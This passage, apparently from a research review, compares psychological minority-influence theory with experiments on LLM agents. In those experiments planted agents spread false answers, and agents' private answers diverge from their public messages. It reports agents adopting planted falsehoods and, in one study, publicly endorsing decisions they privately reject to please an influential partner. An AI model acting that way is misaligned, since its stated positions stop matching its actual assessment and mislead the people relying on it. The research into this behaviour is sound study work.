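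The ordinary agents must see the whole conversation with names attached, or they cannot tell whether the minority is consistent. Each must also see its own earlier answers in every version of the experiment. Ni found that one small model gave in to a majority on 8% of questions when it could see its previous answer and on 89% when it could not. The scripted messages should also match in tone, because *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that confident wording made models conform more.

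Runs without the scripted agents would also show how much opinions drift on their own. The final question should have the same neutral wording in every run, because wording can affect how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

With agents, unlike with people, a researcher can ask for impressions of the minority without affecting the opinions they report. The researcher can copy the finished conversation into two separate calls, ask for an opinion in one, and ask in the other which members changed their position and how committed each seemed. If the agents can't identify the steady pair, a failure to respond to steadiness is little evidence against the theory.

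The experiment would probably need many runs. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents changed their answer in 7.7% of cases when the researchers forced another agent to oppose them, and in 6.4% of cases in an ordinary debate. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 6,000 independent answers in each version of the experiment. Answers from sixteen agents that have read the same conversation are not independent.

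## What agents answer in private when a minority insists

Moscovici's theory predicts that a persistent minority changes what people answer alone more than what they say in front of the group. To test this on agents, researchers need a private and a public answer from the same agent at nearly the same moment. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, collected both in every round of a factual discussion. They found that private answers changed much more than public ones, as Moscovici predicted, but the agents changed their answers in ways his theory does not describe.

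### Ten agents and one false answer

Each discussion involved ten agents running on the same model and lasted 16 rounds. It opened with a factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. The researchers planted zero, one or three agents. In this example, the planted agents had to argue that Muriel Spark wrote the novel, although John Wyndham did. They were told to present the claim confidently, push back when others doubted it, and support anyone who partly accepted it. They were also told not to invent citations, so they could do little more than repeat the claim with confidence.

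Each ordinary agent had a name, a trait such as "teacher" or "engineer", and instructions to compare what others had said, agree or disagree, and ask questions. The instructions did not warn about false claims.

Every agent posted one message per round, in an order that changed each time, and could read the messages from the current round and the previous five. Before the discussion and after each round, the controlling program asked each ordinary agent the factual question in a separate call and kept the reply out of the chat. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled these private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and also labelled the public stance of each message.

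The 143 questions came from three public question sets. The researchers kept only questions that a screening model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the chosen false answer, so if that answer became common later, the planted agents were almost certainly the reason. They ran each question once for every combination of the six models and the numbers of planted agents, which made 2,574 discussions.

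At the end, 0.6% of ordinary agents privately gave the false answer with no planted agents, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three. With three planted agents, the rate ranged from 27% to 81% depending on the model and question set.

About four ordinary agents ended up with the false answer whether the group of ten had one planted agent or three, because three planted agents have only seven others to persuade and one has nine. Counting the planted agents, about five of the ten supported the false answer when there was one planted agent, and about seven when there were three. The three planted agents therefore began as a minority, but by the end, on average, most of the group privately agreed with them.

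### What the agents said and what they answered

In one discussion, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite considered where the Dutch painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but three planted agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, argued for Orchies, a town in northern France. After the first round, an ordinary agent named Grace privately answered Orchies. In the next message to the group, Grace noted that many members had come across Amsterdam as the answer, expressed appreciation for Carol's and Alice's confidence in Orchies, and asked whether there was a reason for the discrepancy. The judge labelled this message hedging. After the round, Grace privately answered Orchies again, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam".

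Anyone who read only the chat would think Grace was undecided. The second private answer closely follows Carol's argument that Orchies was correct despite the prevalence of Amsterdam, so it may repeat the chat rather than result from checking the claim.

Huang and colleagues call a turn exposed if at least one planted agent has already spoken. With three planted agents, ordinary agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of exposed turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7%. The table breaks down their public stance by their private answer after the round.

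| Public stance towards the false answer | Private answer false | Private answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Hedged, ignored it or wrote something unrelated | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% | 61.9% |

Compliance, in which an agent openly endorses the false answer but privately keeps the true one, was rare. Most agents that privately gave the false answer avoided openly taking a clear position.

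Part of this gap could arise because nobody in a chat has to state an answer. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their turns, so the chat didn't prevent agents from taking sides. But an agent that accepts Orchies has less reason to speak up than one that believes the answer is Amsterdam, because the planted agents are already repeating Orchies. The researchers also acknowledge that their judge may have missed implied endorsements, so the real gap may be smaller than the one they measured.

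### Whether the false answer was the agent's own

The researchers told agents to answer the private question using their own knowledge and what the group had discussed, so some may have been summarising the discussion. To check, the researchers rebuilt the saved conversations for a sample of the questions and asked the same agents again with different instructions. The table gives the results after the final round with three planted agents.

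| What the researchers asked for | False answers | Originally false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion (original) | 58.8% | n/a |
| The answer the agent itself believed | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, without showing which messages were its own | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| The answer the group had settled on | 61.5% | 89.6% |

When the researchers asked for the agent's own view, only 9.1% of the false answers changed to the true one. On average, then, little of the effect came from agents summarising the discussion instead of giving their own view, though this mattered more for some models. The rate of false answers fell from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 but hardly changed for Mistral Small 3.2. Hiding which messages were the agent's own made almost no difference, so agents were not just staying consistent with what they had said earlier.

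Answers to the question about the group fit poorly with a minority-influence interpretation. Of the agents that gave the false answer as their own view, 92.4% also reported that the group had settled on it. In Moscovici's theory, a convert comes to agree with a few people while knowing that most of the group does not, but these agents apparently thought they were agreeing with the group. Huang and colleagues describe the false answers as conformity to the consensus an agent perceives. However, the direction of cause is uncertain, because an agent that has accepted Orchies may read other agents' hedging as agreement.

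Timing does not seem to explain most of the gap. An agent could reject the claim in its message, be persuaded later in the round, and then privately give the false answer, but 87.7% of the false answers recorded after a round were already false before it. The gap also appears when no other message could come between an agent's message and its private answer. This was the case for the first speaker in each round, using its answer from just before it spoke, and for the last speaker, using its answer from just after. When their private answers were false, first speakers still hedged on or ignored the claim in 56.2% of turns and last speakers in 54.0%, compared with 57.8% across all turns.

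The researchers also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel 200 private answers. The two judges agreed on 87.5% of them after weighting, and correcting for their disagreements lowered the final rate from 60.5% to 57.8%. The size of the gap also depends on the labels for public stance, which is harder to label, and the researchers report no such check for it.

Even if an agent keeps giving a wrong answer in private, its model may still represent the correct one. In the two Qwen models that Ni studied, artificially strengthening the representation of the fact behind the original answer made agents that had yielded go back to that answer.

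### Why the agents did not speak up

A large private change with little open agreement fits conversion theory. But the theory's explanation, that people keep quiet to avoid becoming deviants, fits these agents poorly. By the final round, nearly all the agents that had adopted the false answer thought the group had adopted it too, so they would not have expected endorsing it to set them apart.

The agents also had little reason to treat the private question as private. Its wording did not rule out the others seeing the reply, and the agents' instructions still placed them in a group chat. The difference in task was clearer, because the chat instructions encouraged agents to compare views and ask questions, while the private question required a one-sentence answer. That difference could make an agent's private answer differ from what it wrote in the chat, even if it ignored who was reading.

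A researcher could test this by asking the same one-sentence question in two separate calls, one promising secrecy and the other saying that the reply would go to the group. If agents gave the same answers to both, their audience would not explain the gap. The test would be worth trying because most of the models that Bito and colleagues tested responded to a similar contrast between a secret and a named ballot.

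The agents' results only partly match the 1994 meta-analysis of experiments on people by Wood and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite as evidence of the same pattern. The meta-analysis mainly found a gap between direct and indirect questions, not between public and private answers. The agents' private question was direct, so the gap between their public and private answers is closer to Moscovici's prediction than to the average result for people.

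### How quickly the answers changed

In five of the six models, false private answers reached half their final level within one round. About 80% of the eventual change had happened by the fourth round. Conversion theory describes a slower process. Moscovici and Personnaz expected people to start checking the claim only "after a while, if the minority persists".

By the end of the first round, an agent had read only one message from each of the three planted agents. The planted agents could show that they agreed with one another, but none had yet had time to persist against opposition. Much of the change therefore happened before the other agents could have inferred from the planted agents' persistence that they were convinced of their position.

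GPT-OSS-120B was the exception. After the first round, 23% of its agents gave the false answer, the lowest rate of any model, but by the end about 76% did, the highest rate. This is closer to the doubt followed by change that Moscovici described, but it could also happen if the model needed to read more copies of a claim before repeating it.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) compared a single false report with continued insistence. GPT-5.5 agents tried to establish the facts of 120 stories, with some of the true evidence available only to particular agents. In one condition, an agent gave false testimony once and then left, while in another it stayed. Its departure reduced repetition of the claim, but in both conditions about 70% to 72% of the agents that referred to the claim adopted it. These agents may have had better reason to trust a single report than Huang and colleagues' agents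 had, since a witness could know something that nobody else did.

Some of the rapid change may also have come from the false answer's presence in the text, regardless of who gave it. Hu and Qu's small models changed their answers even when the text named no speaker. A wrong answer in a corrupted log changed 67.7% of their correct answers, and when the researchers hid the multiple-choice options from two models, the repeated answer still changed 75.4%. In Huang and colleagues' discussions without planted agents, no one had a reason to mention the false answer, so those discussions rule out spontaneous drift towards it but not the effect of seeing it in the text.

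### Whether the agents checked the claim

The planted agents contradicted facts that the models often knew, but this knowledge gave the ordinary agents limited protection. In a sample of discussions with one planted agent, 33.0% of the ordinary agents that had known the correct answer beforehand ended with the false one, compared with 39.3% of all ordinary agents. If agents had validated the claim as Moscovici thought people do, their knowledge should have protected them more.

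Equally knowledgeable models also behaved very differently. On one question set, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3 both knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three planted agents, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, while HY3 did so on only 25%. The experiment does not identify what made HY3 more resistant. A tendency to check claims could explain it, and so could giving less weight to anything in the chat.

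A model can also check a claim and still accept it because it made a mistake while checking. The study did not examine the agents' reasoning, so it provides no direct evidence on whether they compared the claim with what they knew. Researchers could test for validation by giving the planted agents strong arguments in some discussions and weak ones in others, as psychologists have done with people.

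### Open agreement before private change

The 1969 colour experiment found more private change among students who had never joined the minority in saying "green" in front of the group, but the agents showed more private change when they had sided with the minority publicly.

Huang and colleagues tracked agents that held the true answer before a round. After the round, 2.3% of those that had corrected the false claim in public gave the false answer, compared with 39.7% of those that had endorsed it. Agents that hedged or kept quiet had rates in between.

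Some agents may have changed their minds during the round before endorsing the claim. The first speakers in each round provide a better test, because they had read no new messages since their last private answer. Among them, 1.8% switched after correcting the claim and 27.8% after endorsing it. The difference remained when agents could not tell which earlier messages were their own.

People can come to believe what they have already said or done in public, and this looks more like that process than like conversion. The explanation could be simpler for an agent, since each endorsement adds another copy of the false answer to the text the agent reads next.

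However, nobody assigned agents to endorse or correct the claim. An agent that endorses an answer it has just privately rejected may already be close to switching, and a one-sentence private answer doesn't show how close. The 1969 comparison had a similar weakness. A firmer test would be to insert a scripted endorsement or correction into the agent's earlier messages and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

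### Numbers and the spread among ordinary agents

With three planted agents in a group of ten, an ordinary agent that did not yet hold the false answer adopted it in 9% of rounds when no other ordinary agent had, and in 66% of rounds when five or more had. This resembles the effect of numbers in Latane and Wolf's social impact theory. In the second case, the agent faced a large majority, since at least eight of the ten agents, including the planted ones, supported the false answer.

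Going from one planted agent to three raised the final share of false answers from 44.8% to 60.5%, a factor of 1.35, which also roughly fits the theory. If influence grows as N^t, where N is the number of planted agents, then 3^t = 1.35 and t is about 0.27, so each additional agent had less effect than the one before. But any percentage has to level off as it approaches 100, and other formulas would fit two points equally well.

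The rise from 9% to 66% probably exaggerates how much the converted agents influenced the others. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model and read nearly the same messages, so a false answer plausible enough to persuade five of them might have persuaded a sixth even if the five had kept quiet. Most of the converted agents were not endorsing the answer in the discussion anyway. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the number of correct peers themselves, and their agents' accuracy rose most sharply when the correct peers were no longer outnumbered. The number of agents giving an answer can therefore influence the others, but Huang and colleagues' figures do not establish how much of the false answer's spread it caused.

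The researchers also paired a planted agent with a single ordinary agent. In pairs, 45.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the planted agent wrote half of the messages in a pair and only a tenth in a group. A pair has no minority, so the planted agent did not need minority status to have this much influence.

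Models differed widely around this average. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer 83.3% of the time in pairs but 45.9% of the time in groups, so the other ordinary agents seem to have protected it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ended with the false answer more often in groups (70.7%) than in pairs (46.7%). This comparison used only 30 questions per model, so the figures for individual models are rough.

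### Whether the change lasts or reaches related questions

The planted agents stayed throughout these discussions, and the private question always included the last five rounds of messages. The results therefore cannot show whether agents would have kept giving the false answers once the minority and its messages were gone.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an agent spreading a false claim goes silent. Their networks had one planted agent and five ordinary ones, which exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a shared collection of articles. For five rounds, the planted agent promoted a claim about something that did not exist. It then went silent, and the others continued for five more rounds.

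In the two small models tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points after the planted agent stopped, whether the claims were plausible or absurd. Keeping the planted agent active added at most 2.6 points. Continued insistence was therefore unnecessary once agents had accepted the claim. But the planted agent's articles were still available, and agents that accepted the claim kept publishing their own. The ordinary agents also kept their notes, so they always had text that supported the claim. The experiment also did not measure private answers, because each agent shared its stance with its neighbours.

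The accepted claims were less durable when someone contradicted them. In another test, Yu and colleagues sent a correction to every ordinary agent after the planted agent had stopped, and acceptance fell to 27.8%, compared with 84.4% without a countermeasure. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%. In the experiments on people, by contrast, those who adopted opinions from a minority with strong arguments resisted an opposing message. The comparison is loose because a correction sent to everyone may carry more authority than an ordinary counterargument.

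Some stronger models accepted fewer of the claims. Averaged over three network layouts, the final acceptance rate was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 85.0% or more for every Qwen3 model. Huang and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, so the rates they found may not hold for stronger ones.

Neither study included an indirect question, although conversion theory expects a minority's influence to appear most clearly in the answers to such questions. For Grace, one such question would be which present-day country the painter was born in. An agent that had accepted the claim should answer France, while one that had only picked up the word "Orchies" might still answer the Netherlands.

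Huang and colleagues also never tested a planted majority. Seven planted agents facing three ordinary ones might have produced the same gap between private answers and public messages, which would mean the gap does not depend on the planted agents being a minority. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* reports the reverse gap under a majority norm, with agents conforming in public 64% to 94% of the time despite private opposition. But its researchers assigned the agents their private views, whereas Huang and colleagues measured answers that the models already tended to give. Comparing the two results therefore cannot replace an experiment that varies only the number of planted agents on each side.

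## What agents answer in private when a majority presses

Moscovici expected majorities to produce compliance, and several studies report this in language-model agents. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney published one of the first in 2024. Huang and colleagues list it among the studies in which agents mostly agreed during a discussion but kept their own view, or returned to it, in private. Later studies are larger, but not all of them put agents under pressure from a majority, and the largest did not ask agents for their own view again after the discussion began.

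### Sixteen opponents who keep quiet

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, Yashwanth YS looked for pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, twenty agents discussed a proposal, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The instructions gave sixteen agents a private belief against the proposal and four a private belief in favour. The sixteen opponents also read why everyone else seemed to approve, and their goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

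Each agent first gave its view in a separate call, where it was told that nobody else would see the reply. The group then talked for two rounds, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. The share of opponents that conformed in public ranged from 64% with GPT-4o-mini to 94% with Kimi-K2.7. With Kimi-K2.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, most opponents conformed in all 100 scenarios.

The gap between public and private answers is large, but the instructions created much of it. Throughout the discussion, the agents could still see the text that assigned their private beliefs. YS also measured private views only before the discussion, so it can't show whether they changed under pressure.

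The scoring was also biased towards conformity. A program searched each message for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable" and counted any message without them as conforming. An opponent that only asked a question could therefore add to the conformity rate. When people judged a sample of the results, they found more conformity than the program did (70.1% against 57.8%), but they also had to label each result as either conforming or dissenting.

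To test whether the agents were just following instructions, YS removed the description of apparent support and the goal of fitting in. Average conformity across the eight models fell from 85% to 72%, with individual models between 52% and 92%. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 79% to 89%. The two removed passages therefore explain only a small part of the effect. But the agents could still read who had endorsed the proposal, and the scenarios were written to make that endorsement a reason not to dissent. The leaf-blower scenario, for example, included a warning that opponents could look anti-environment.

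It is also doubtful that all the agents thought they were alone in opposing the proposal. After the discussion, opponents estimated what share of the group privately opposed it. The true share was 80%. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66%, and only 15% of its agents put the figure below half, yet most of its opponents had conformed. GPT-4o's average was 49%, which fits pluralistic ignorance better. The reported figures for Kimi-K2.7 are inconsistent, since the average estimate was 42% but almost no agent gave an estimate below 50%.

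### One dissenting message

YS then added a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" It ran two more rounds and counted a scenario as a cascade if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26% with any of the other seven models, and never with Kimi-K2.7.

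When the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who agreed, the rate rose from 48% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claiming that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition was less effective, with rates of 25% for GPT-4o and 36% for Llama. No version of the message had an effect on Kimi-K2.7.

These results give little evidence about whether minorities can convert agents. The dissenter spoke only once, so the others never saw it hold its position under pressure. Sixteen of the twenty agents had also been instructed to hold the same view already, so in a cascade they would have been voicing that view rather than changing their minds. The experiment is more relevant to a step that Moscovici's theory leaves unexplained, in which people who have already changed their minds begin to say so. With most of these models, a single dissenter was seldom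 enough to get the others to speak up.

### A powerful partner

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, compared public and private answers more closely. Two agents spent five rounds discussing whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. On every turn, each agent gave its decision once off the record and once in public. Both prompts contained the same role and conversation, and the off-the-record reply never appeared in the agent's later prompts.

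In some runs, the instructions gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a grant application that would depend on the other's support. The table shows how often that agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed.

| Model | No added reason | Past relationship | Expected future relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
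| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

On average, the rate rose from about 3% to 40%. Agents were also promised confidentiality in the runs with no added reason, so the promise alone does not explain the increase. When the background strengthened each agent's own role but gave it no reason to please the other, public and private answers differed in only 0.5% of turns. Some agents explained themselves off the record. One wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for the promotion was insufficient.

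This is good evidence that agents can comply without being told to. However, the pressure came from one partner with influence over the agent's career or funding. In Seyranian and colleagues' terms, the partner was a majority in power but not in number. The results may not apply to an agent that faces nine colleagues with no power over it.

Low rates are also ambiguous, because an agent gives the same answer in both calls whether it resists its partner or is sincerely persuaded. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been independent, or it may have changed its mind on some turns. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare its off-the-record decisions with and without the pressure.

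### Larger majorities and second answers

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng and colleagues put models in groups with six scripted peers and gave them 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. When all six peers gave a wrong answer in a single round, the largest model from each of five families abandoned between 10.0% (Llama3.1-405B) and 39.7% (Gemma2-27B) of the correct answers it had given alone.

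Llama3-70B's measured conformity fell sharply when the majority shrank from six peers to three, but this was in a different setup. The majority had been wrong in earlier rounds and gave the right answer in the last one. The model counted as conforming if it now got the question wrong, which meant rejecting the majority's current answer. Its errors may show distrust of peers with a bad record, but they don't show that six agreeing peers exert more pressure than three.

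Weng and colleagues report that larger majorities also produced more conformity when peers gave a wrong answer after earning the model's trust, a setup closer to Asch's. But a single dissenter did not always reduce conformity. Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers disagreed with the others.

The study's closest measure of private opinion was a follow-up question. In 514 cases where a model had conformed, the researchers asked it to explain its answer and then asked what it would choose if it had to answer again. Llama3-70B chose a different answer in 59% of its cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 12%. This could mean that Llama3-70B had mostly complied without accepting the majority's answer, while Qwen2-72B had mostly accepted it.

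The follow-up is weak evidence for either conclusion. Asking a model to justify an answer may itself prompt it to change that answer, and nothing suggested that the second answer was more private than the first. In some of the 514 cases, the peers had also corrected the model's mistake, so it had good reason to keep its new answer.

### Looking for the abandoned premise

Ni looked inside the model for the unstated fact, or premise, behind its original answer, rather than asking it for a private answer. For example, a model asked to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to work out "Spain", although nobody writes that word. Each agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again.

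Ni used a Jacobian lens to examine the model's internal numbers as the agent began its second answer. The lens estimates which words the numbers at one layer make the model likely to say. Ni counted the original premise as present if it ranked among the top 100 tokens, in vocabularies of at least 128,000. To allow for chance, Ni subtracted how often an unrelated premise of the same type ranked that high.

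Ni also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer, by artificially strengthening it in agents that had given in. The last column of the table shows how often this made the original answer the most likely reply, with the result for an unrelated premise in brackets.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Premise present, earlier answer visible | Premise present, earlier answer hidden | Original answer restored |
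|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | +85 points | +43 points | 41% (8%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | +22 points | +29 points | 19% (9%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | +24 points | +37 points | At most 4% (similar) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | +3 points | +25 points | 0% |

In three of the four models, agents that had adopted the majority's answer still represented the premise of their original answer. Llama hardly did so when it could see its earlier answer, but did when Ni hid it. Strengthening the premise restored the original answer only in the Qwen models, and Ni chose the most effective strength after seeing the results. Strengthening the original answer itself worked in all four models, so Gemma and Llama could be steered, even though strengthening the premise failed in them.

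Ni calls these agents silent dissenters but cautions that a represented premise is not a belief. In the three models with a clear effect, agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, by 16 to 40 points more than an unrelated premise. If representing a premise were a sign of private opinion, the same groups of agents would seem to both reject and accept the majority's answer.

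The other result comes from a test in which a coordinator ordered agents to give the wrong answer whatever they believed, so they were certainly complying. The original premise was detected by a margin of only 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 4 or less in the other models. The method missed most of the compliance that Ni had deliberately produced, perhaps because a model told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer. A missing premise is therefore not evidence that a majority has changed an agent's mind.

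### When the private answer moves too

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that required combining clues spread across the group. In each round, an agent read what the others had said, and the program then used the same text in two separate calls. One call asked for the agent's public statement, and the other asked for a private answer, with a promise that nobody would see it.

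The researchers concentrated on rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority. They used *c* for the share of these rounds in which the agent's next statement agreed with the majority, and *a* for the share of those statements that its new private answer matched. They call *c* the withholding rate, but it includes agents that the majority had persuaded. The two outcomes can be separated:

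compliance = c(1 − a)

public and private change = ca

Suppose an agent states the majority's answer in half of these rounds, and its private answer also changes in 80% of those. Then both answers change in 40% of the rounds, and the agent complies, changing only its public answer, in 10%.

Mansuri and colleagues found that models which reason before answering stated the majority's answer less often than other models, but when they did state it, their private answers were more likely to change too. Switching off reasoning in the same models made private change less common. In a follow-up with four models, only GPT-4o-mini had given different answers in public and in private.

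This counts against the claim that majorities get only compliance from agents. The private call didn't show the agent its new public statement, so the agent couldn't have just been repeating it. But the other agents had clues that it lacked, so it had a good reason to accept their answer. A majority that offers no new evidence, like the one in the colour experiments, might change private answers less.

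### Whether this is Moscovici's contrast

Together, the results appear to match the theory. Huang and colleagues' planted minorities changed private answers more than public ones, while the agents in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* went along in public with a norm they privately opposed. Huang and colleagues describe their finding as the reverse of what studies of majorities report.

But the two studies differ in how they counted agents that avoided taking sides. YS counted a neutral message as public agreement with the norm, while Huang and colleagues did not count hedging or silence as public agreement with the false answer. Each choice widens the gap between public and private answers in the direction that the study reports.

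A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With three planted agents, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns, and openly rejected it in 7.4% of those. When their private answer was true, they rejected the false one in 61.9% of turns. Suppose that every private answer was either true or false, and that any message short of a rejection counts as agreement, much as it did for YS. Public agreement is then:

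(0.516 × 0.926) + (0.484 × 0.381) ≈ 0.66

On this scoring, public agreement with the minority would be 66%, compared with 52% in private. The gap would then resemble compliance instead of conversion, even though what the agents wrote had not changed.

The studies also differ in whether they assigned or measured private beliefs and in whether they concerned policies or facts. The opponents of a norm had instructions to fit in, whereas Huang and colleagues' ordinary agents had instructions to compare views and ask questions. Results for the same model can vary greatly from task to task. GPT-OSS-120B conformed publicly 92% of the time in YS's discussions, but its public and off-the-record decisions differed in only about 13% of turns when Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave it a reason to please its partner. Because so much changes at once, nobody can attribute a difference between two studies'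 results to the size of the group applying the pressure.

### An experiment with both sources

A researcher could instead give the same agent the same arguments and change only how many others hold each view. The test could use Huang and colleagues' question about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, and a model that consistently answers "Amsterdam" when alone. The group would have one ordinary agent and ten scripted ones, and the conversation would open with a list of everyone's first answer.

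In the minority version, a list shows that three scripted agents answered "Orchies" and seven answered "Amsterdam". In the majority version, the numbers are reversed. Only six scripted agents then speak, three for each town, and their messages are identical in both versions. The other four stay silent, and their entries in the list are the only text that changes. With only one ordinary agent, the minority can't grow into a majority during the discussion.

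After several rounds, the program copies the conversation into two separate calls. Both ask for the birthplace in one sentence, so hedging in the chat cannot create a gap between the two answers. The program tells the agent in one call that the group will see its name and answer, and in the other that nobody will, similar to the named and secret ballots Bito and colleagues used. Neither reply goes back into the conversation. A control version in which no one mentions Orchies shows how often the agent would have given that answer anyway.

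Moscovici's contrast requires the minority to have more influence in private than in public, the majority to have less, and the minority to change more private answers than the majority does. Suppose the minority obtains "Orchies" in 10% of public answers and 30% of private ones, and the majority in 60% and 15%. These figures would fit his contrast. If they were instead 10% and 15% for the minority and 60% and 50% for the majority, the gaps would still point in opposite directions, but the majority would have changed over three times as many private answers. The researcher therefore has to compare the private answers directly, which Moscovici and Lage did not do in 1976.

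In another copy of the conversation, the experimenter should ask the agent which town most of the group supports. In Huang and colleagues' study, most of the agents that privately adopted the false answer thought the group had settled on it. If the ordinary agent makes the same mistake here, it has not perceived the minority as a minority. In further copies, the experimenter can test for indirect change by asking which present-day country the painter was born in, and for lasting change by replacing the conversation with the agent's own notes.

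Listing numbers may create too little conflict, as critics of Mackie's experiments argued, so the researcher should also run a version in which all ten scripted agents speak. The majority's answer would then also appear more often in the text. To measure the effect of this repetition, the researcher can present the same messages without speakers, as Hu and Qu did, and subtract the change they produce. If the majority's advantage disappears, the agents were responding to how often they had read "Orchies" rather than to how many others believed it.

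## Whether groups accept a minority more readily when it is right

If people check a minority's claim against the object, as Moscovici's idea of validation implies, true claims should persuade more people than false ones. A member who refuses to change position would then correct a mistaken group more easily than mislead a well-informed one. The colour experiments don't support this, because the confederates who shifted people's later judgments were wrong. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on the 1974 study of patterned answers, argued that a minority can improve a group's thinking even when it is wrong and persuades no one.

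### Dissent as a stimulus to thought

In *Differential Contributions of Majority and Minority Influence* (1986), Nemeth argued that people who face a majority suspect it is right and find the disagreement stressful, so they concentrate on its position. People who face a minority assume at first that it is wrong and find the disagreement less stressful. If the minority persists, they begin to wonder what it has noticed. They then look at the problem from several directions and may find an answer that neither side proposed.

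Nemeth and Wachtler reported an experiment of this kind in 1983. Participants saw a standard figure and six comparison figures, and had to name every comparison figure that contained the standard one. Confederates, who made up either a majority or a minority of the group, named a figure that was hard to judge, and their choice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Participants who faced a majority tended to copy its answers. Those who faced a minority copied less but found more of the correct figures that nobody had suggested, even when the minority was wrong.

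Unlike conversion theory, this theory predicts that in the class debating its exam, two students who argue for an oral exam might lead the others to think of assessed coursework. A researcher who counted only support for oral exams would conclude that the two had no influence.

The hidden figures task suits the theory unusually well because it has several correct answers, and anyone who keeps looking may find another. Wider thinking can do less for a group that must choose between two options, though it can still help if the members hold different information. In a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, which Mansuri and colleagues cite, groups of three could identify the best job candidate only by combining what each member knew. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand succeeded more often than groups that had agreed on a poor candidate, even when nobody had initially favoured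 the best one.

Dissent may also give people the courage to resist a majority later, as Butera and colleagues note. They cite a 1988 study by Nemeth and Chiles in which people who had heard a dissenter call blue slides green were better able to resist a majority that later called red slides orange. The dissenter was wrong about the blue slides, so people learned from the example of dissent, not its content.

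### Sincere and assigned dissent

Even if a wrong dissenter can help a group, appointing one may not work as well. In 2001, Nemeth and several colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate, who argues the opposing case because the role requires it. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocate tended to make people think of further reasons for the view they already held. One explanation is that people can answer a devil's advocate without asking why anyone would believe the argument.

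Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, however, found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. The two results are compatible because Schwenk did not compare devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Either kind of dissent may also help only if the group listens. In a 2001 study of work teams, de Dreu and West found that minority dissent was associated with more innovation only in teams whose members took a large part in decisions.

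Planted agents resemble devil's advocates, but their dissent may look sincere to the other agents. A researcher could test Nemeth's distinction between sincere and role-played dissent by sending the same messages to two groups of agents and telling only one group that the dissenter is playing a role.

### When a correct minority can grow

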